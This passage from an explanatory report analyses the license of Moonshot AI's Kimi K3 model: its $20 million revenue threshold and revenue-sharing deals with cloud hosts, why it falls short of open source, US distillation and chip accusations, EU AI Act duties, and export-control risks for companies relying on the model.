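It could also sell the fine-tuned weights as a download for customers to run on their own machines. That doesn't seem to be Model as a Service, because customers get a copy rather than access to a running model. A firm of any size could apparently do this without an agreement if nobody in its group sells model access. Its customers would receive K3's license conditions along with the weights.

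The license sets no amount of extra training after which a model stops being derived from K3. Cursor said that about a quarter of the total computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model and the rest into its own training, eWeek reports. A model like that still starts from Moonshot's weights, so it would be hard to argue that it isn't a derivative work. The case is less clear for a model that was trained on K3's answers but contains none of K3's weights.

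### Why it isn't an open-source license

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria. Under criterion 7, everyone who receives the program must have the same rights without signing an additional license. Section 2 of the K3 license conflicts most directly with this criterion because it requires large hosts to sign one.

Section 2 also conflicts with two rules against discrimination. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and the K3 license treats companies differently according to their revenue. Criterion 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavor, and the license singles out the business of selling model access. The OSI explains criterion 6 by saying that it wants commercial users to join the community and not feel excluded.

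The display duty might have disqualified the license even without section 2. Fleming (2025) argued that K2's version breaks criterion 6, criterion 10 or both, because it assumes that every product has a user interface. Criterion 10 requires licenses to be neutral about technology, and an API, for example, has no screen to show a name on. Fontana's intuition was also that the clause doesn't conform, but he was less sure that a clearer version would fail merely because it applied only to large companies. He noted that some differences in treatment are acceptable, such as an option in the GPL, a widely used open-source license, that is only for noncommercial distribution.

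Even the condition about obeying the law may conflict with the Open Source Definition. In its notes on criterion 5, the OSI says a license may remind users to obey the law but may not itself incorporate export restrictions. Section 1 goes beyond a reminder by making legal compliance a condition of the permission.

A plain MIT license would resolve these license problems, but K3 still wouldn't be open source under the OSI's newer standard for AI, the Open Source AI Definition of 2024. *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser et al., 2026) explains that the definition requires the complete training code and enough information about the training data for others to recreate the system. Moonshot published neither. The paper's own standard also requires the training data itself, which very few models provide, among them the Allen Institute's OLMo.

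K3 is open-weight in the usual sense, because anyone can download the weights, but the term doesn't cover what a business may do with them. One commenter on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page argued that K3 isn't open-weight, since large hosts need permission.

### Is $20 million too low?

Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Commenters on Hugging Face made a similar argument, pointing out that the license counts revenue rather than profit and that hosts have very high costs. One estimated the hardware for K3 at about $1 million and concluded that no company below the threshold could run it.

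That conclusion goes too far. At $5 per GPU-hour, a machine with eight B300s costs about $350,000 a year to rent, which a company with a few million dollars in revenue could afford. Such a company could also sell a fair amount of access before it reached the threshold. One fully busy machine with eight GB300s would bring in about $740,000 a year at Moonshot's prices, assuming the speed LMSYS measured for programming agents and the same mix of tokens as the earlier comparison between the API and a private machine. Reaching $20 million from K3 alone would take about 27 such machines.

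Some established hosts are also below the threshold. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had 2025 revenue of about $7.7 million, according to a prospectus Huxiu cites.

The point about revenue and profit is stronger. A host with $21 million in revenue and $20 million in costs makes $1 million in profit, and paying Moonshot 5% of revenue would use up all of that profit. A large cloud company can make up for a thin margin on K3 with its other services, but a specialist host can't. Moonshot could offer small hosts easier terms, but they can't count on that when they decide to build a business on K3.

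One argument for the threshold is that it helps Moonshot recover the cost of training. Interconnected notes that Chinese developers have earned money from their open models mainly through their own APIs, while other hosts sold access to the same models and kept the revenue. A cloud company could do this with K2 without paying Moonshot, because K2's license allowed it. For K3, Moonshot asks for a share only from companies that sell model access or belong to the same group as one that does. Researchers, small hosts and nearly all ordinary businesses can still use the model for free. Another commenter on Hugging Face argued that without the threshold, very large companies could make a lot of money from work that Moonshot paid for.

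Other Chinese developers' license terms vary, according to Huxiu. MiniMax set the same $20 million threshold for its M3 model, after banning all commercial use of its earlier M2.7. Alibaba set the threshold at $50 million for its largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, and kept the open-source Apache 2.0 license for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek still releases V4-Pro under the MIT license but raised its peak-time API prices by 350%.

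Moonshot could probably raise its threshold to Alibaba's level without losing much revenue, since most of it is likely to come from the largest cloud companies. A test based on revenue from K3 would also be fairer to groups like the retailer's. But it would be harder to enforce, because Moonshot would have to rely on each host's own figures for K3, while many large companies publish their total revenue.

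## Hosting deals and legal risks beyond the license

Seven companies were selling K3 through OpenRouter on release day. Any of them that belonged to a group above the license's $20 million threshold needed a signed agreement by then. Interconnected wrote that day that US companies were making such agreements.

Most terms of Moonshot's hosting deals are private. In July Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, but not how they split the money. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) reported on August 26 that some smaller cloud platforms had signed similar agreements. Its unnamed sources said Moonshot was seeking a revenue share of up to 30% from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, in line with what it had proposed to other large customers.

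Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has since made K3 generally available on Bedrock, its service for model access, according to a company announcement of September 21 reprinted in Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026). AWS already offered an earlier Kimi model there and planned to add newer ones, according to IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* ("Moonshot's Kimi expands its global business with AWS", 2026). The September 21 announcement doesn't mention payments to Moonshot, but Yicai's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* ("Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas clouds takes effect", 2026) reported the same day that the launch put the rumored revenue sharing into practice, with Moonshot's share based on how much customers use the model.

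TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* ("Amazon officially adds Kimi K3") says this is the first time a Chinese company has supplied the three largest global clouds on a revenue-sharing basis, but Amazon is the only one of the three it names.

Microsoft's customers had access to K3 before the talks became public. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Fireworks AI runs the model, while Microsoft handles purchasing, user accounts and billing. If Fireworks is a certified partner under the K3 license, Microsoft may not need its own agreement for this arrangement.

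| Company | Status of K3 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chinasoft | Agreement disclosed in July | Revenue share, split undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Available through Fireworks since July; direct deal under discussion in August | Not public |
| Amazon | On Bedrock since September | Reported revenue share, percentage not public |
| Alibaba Cloud | On its Bailian platform by September | Reported to be similar to Amazon's |
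| Google | In talks in August | No deal reported |

Amazon now also competes with Moonshot. In early December it released its own open model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, and presented it as better value than K3, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* ("Amazon releases open model with 1.1 trillion parameters", 2026). A cloud company that pays Moonshot a share of its K3 revenue has a reason to steer customers toward its own model, because it keeps all of that revenue.

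### What a 30% share costs a host

Take the earlier example of a fully busy machine with eight GB300s, rented at $5 per GPU-hour and charging Moonshot's prices, and suppose the host agrees to the full 30%:

| Per year | No revenue share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $740,000 | $740,000 |
| Payment to Moonshot | – | $222,000 |
| Machine rental | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Left for staff, other costs and profit | $390,000 | $168,000 |
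| How busy the machine must be to cover its rent | 47% | 68% |

The payment takes 57% of what the host would otherwise have left, so the host has little room to charge less than Moonshot. This may be one reason most of the first hosts matched Moonshot's prices. Large clouds own their hardware and can afford the payment more easily. Any of these hosts may have negotiated a lower percentage.

In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot and the US clouds had not yet agreed on how to divide revenue, who could access which data, or how to audit token counts. Moonshot needs an audit because it can't see what happens on another company's servers. The audit could use daily totals of new input, reused input and output tokens, without access to anyone's prompts. A business with confidential data may want to ask its host whether the host's contract with Moonshot allows access to more than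 these totals.

Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026) advises cloud resellers to consider data governance, the continuity of these contracts and possible US restrictions.

### The accusations in Washington

K3 revived a dispute over whether the US should restrict Chinese models. Parts of the Trump administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models, according to a July 20 Axios report summarized in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026). On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and trade blacklisting for Chinese companies that steal American technology through distillation (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms*, 2026).

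A day later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he described an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies.

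Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, telling China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the architecture, Reuters reports. This doesn't fully answer Kratsios, because a company could make such changes and also distill. Changes such as KDA and Attention Residuals make pre-training more efficient, whereas answers from Fable would be most useful in post-training, as examples of how to carry out a task. The K3 report attributes the fine-tuning examples to earlier Kimi models, but outsiders can't check this without the training data.

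The chip accusation is also unresolved. Feng (2026) notes in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used for training. Kratsios said only "likely" when describing the purpose of the GB300s. Buying restricted servers is also different from renting time on servers in another country, and US rules on renting were much looser until November.

A customer isn't a party to either dispute. If Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms of service, Anthropic's contract claim would be against Moonshot or whoever held the accounts. Other claims against K3 users are conceivable, for example over trade secrets, but they would be harder to make because Anthropic sells Fable's answers to the public. The K3 license has no warranty against infringement, so a user facing such a claim would have to pay for its own defense.

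No sanctions on Moonshot or general ban on Chinese models seem to have followed by early December 2026. Amazon's September launch would hardly have been possible under full sanctions. The administration has held back before. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved adding those companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but that the administration had delayed the move to avoid friction with Beijing.

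### Would a ban work?

*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that a US ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and do little against cyberattacks, since developers elsewhere could still use the models. It also argues that a ban could harm talks with Beijing on AI safety. Some people in the US also worry about competition, because American companies increasingly use Chinese models to save money.

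These are good arguments against a ban as a security measure, but they are weaker against sanctions meant to punish theft, if the government can prove the theft. Sanctions could be effective even if copies of K3 stayed in use, because they could cut off Moonshot's income from American hosts. The next company would then have to weigh the risk of a similar loss before distilling a US model on a large scale.

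The K3 license makes this easier, because hosts of earlier Kimi models needed no contract with Moonshot. According to Interconnected, former Biden administration official Peter Harrell doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of freely downloaded weights. US law exempts some transfers of information from sanctions powers, and downloading open weights might qualify.

A revenue-sharing contract is much harder to defend as a mere transfer of information. The government could use at least three tools against Moonshot:

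- An Entity List entry would require licenses for sending US goods, software or technology to Moonshot. It wouldn't in itself stop American companies from using K3.
- Full sanctions would forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot, including paying it a share of revenue.
- The ICTS rule (for information and communications technology and services) lets the Commerce Department block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it finds a security risk. The department has rarely used it.

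If the US sanctioned Moonshot, the K3 license would still require large US hosts to have an agreement with the company, but US law would forbid them to make or carry out one. They would have to stop selling K3 even if a court decided that downloading the weights was legal. A bank that runs K3 internally has no such agreement and pays Moonshot nothing, but its lawyers would still have to consider whether relying on a sanctioned company's license counts as doing business with Moonshot.

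### Does K3 count as open source in the EU?

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers who offer a general-purpose model in the EU, even for free. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt only from the first two duties.

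K3 almost certainly doesn't qualify for the exemption, which requires a free and open-source license. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, terms that disqualify a license include restrictions based on the number of users and a requirement to obtain a separate commercial license for certain uses. The agreement that K3's license requires from large hosts closely matches the second example. The preamble to the Act also excludes models that a developer charges for or monetizes in other ways, as Moonshot does with revenue sharing. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but a company would need a good reason to assume that a court would reject them.

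The license may not matter, because the exemption never applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training, including post-training, took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter and token, K3 would have reached that number after about 16 trillion tokens. K2's pre-training used 15.5 trillion, so K3 would exceed the threshold if it trained on only slightly more text than K2.

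If K3 is over the threshold, Moonshot has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Those duties don't pass to a company that only uses K3. Without the exemption, Moonshot also owes documentation to a company that builds K3 into its own product. That company still has to follow the Act's separate rules for the product, such as those for software that screens job applicants.

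The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, six days after the release. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### When a modified K3 becomes your model

A company that trains K3 further can itself become a provider under the AI Act. According to the Commission's guidelines, this generally happens when the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold:

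| If K3 | Limit for a modifier | Roughly equivalent to training K3 on |
|---|---|---|
| has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 5.3 trillion tokens |
| doesn't have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² operations | 53 billion tokens |

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than the higher limit. LMSYS's 12-hour training run used 64 chips. Even if each chip had performed 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second throughout, a very generous assumption, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²² operations, below both limits.

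By contrast, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 took about three times as much computing as the Kimi base, or nine times the limit, according to the company. A company that did the same with K3 would become a provider. Normally it would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data, but with a systemic-risk model it would also have to notify the Commission and manage the risks.

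### China's draft export controls

On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and give future open-source exports a simpler licensing procedure.

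K3's weights and report had been public for almost three months by then, so the draft probably would not affect them. The main uncertainty is whether Chinese officials would treat a custom license like K3's as open source for future models. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, during this period, so the draft hasn't ended open releases.

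If a new Kimi model used a listed technology, Moonshot might need an export license before sharing it with partners abroad. This could affect preparations for a release, such as the early access to K3's design that made vLLM's first-day support possible. Cloud companies also need the weights early to offer a model from the start. If Moonshot had to wait for a license, foreign hosts would have to start later, even if Chinese customers could use the model immediately.

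### The US rule on remote chip use

Chinese companies had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

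Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A complete loss isn't certain, because data centers can still apply for licenses. The effect would also take time to show, since a model released soon may already have finished most of its training.

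Chinese chips can replace some of the lost capacity. Feng reports that systems with Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 and Huawei's Ascend 910C could run K3 by the day after the release. Such systems help with serving customers, but training a larger successor is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. This rule also makes revenue sharing more valuable to Moonshot, because a host such as Amazon supplies its own chips.

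### Existing copies, hosted access and future models

These measures would have very different effects on a company that has its own copy of K3 and one that uses it through a cloud:

| Measure | Copy already downloaded | K3 on a US cloud | Future Kimi models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Moonshot | Still usable | Could probably continue | Slower, with less access to US technology |
| Full US sanctions on Moonshot | Works, but legally uncertain for US users | Would have to stop | No deals with US hosts |
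| EU order to withdraw K3 | Still works | Could end for EU customers | Depends on Moonshot's response |
| China's export controls, if adopted as drafted | Not affected | Probably not affected | May need a license |
| US rule on remote chip use | Not affected | Not affected | Probably less frequent |

A company that depends on a hosted K3 can reduce the risk by keeping a copy of the weights, the license, and a compatible version of vLLM or SGLang. Storing the 1.56 TB of weights costs roughly $35 a month at typical cloud prices, compared with thousands of dollars for a machine that can run them. If the host had to drop K3, the company could then rent GPUs or move to a host in another country, provided the law still allowed it to use the model.

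Both options take time to arrange, and few companies could find eight available B300s on the day their service stopped. A contract with the host should therefore specify how much notice the host must give before removing K3. Testing another model on the same tasks in advance would also help, preferably one from a different developer, since sanctions on Moonshot would affect K3.1 Pro as well.
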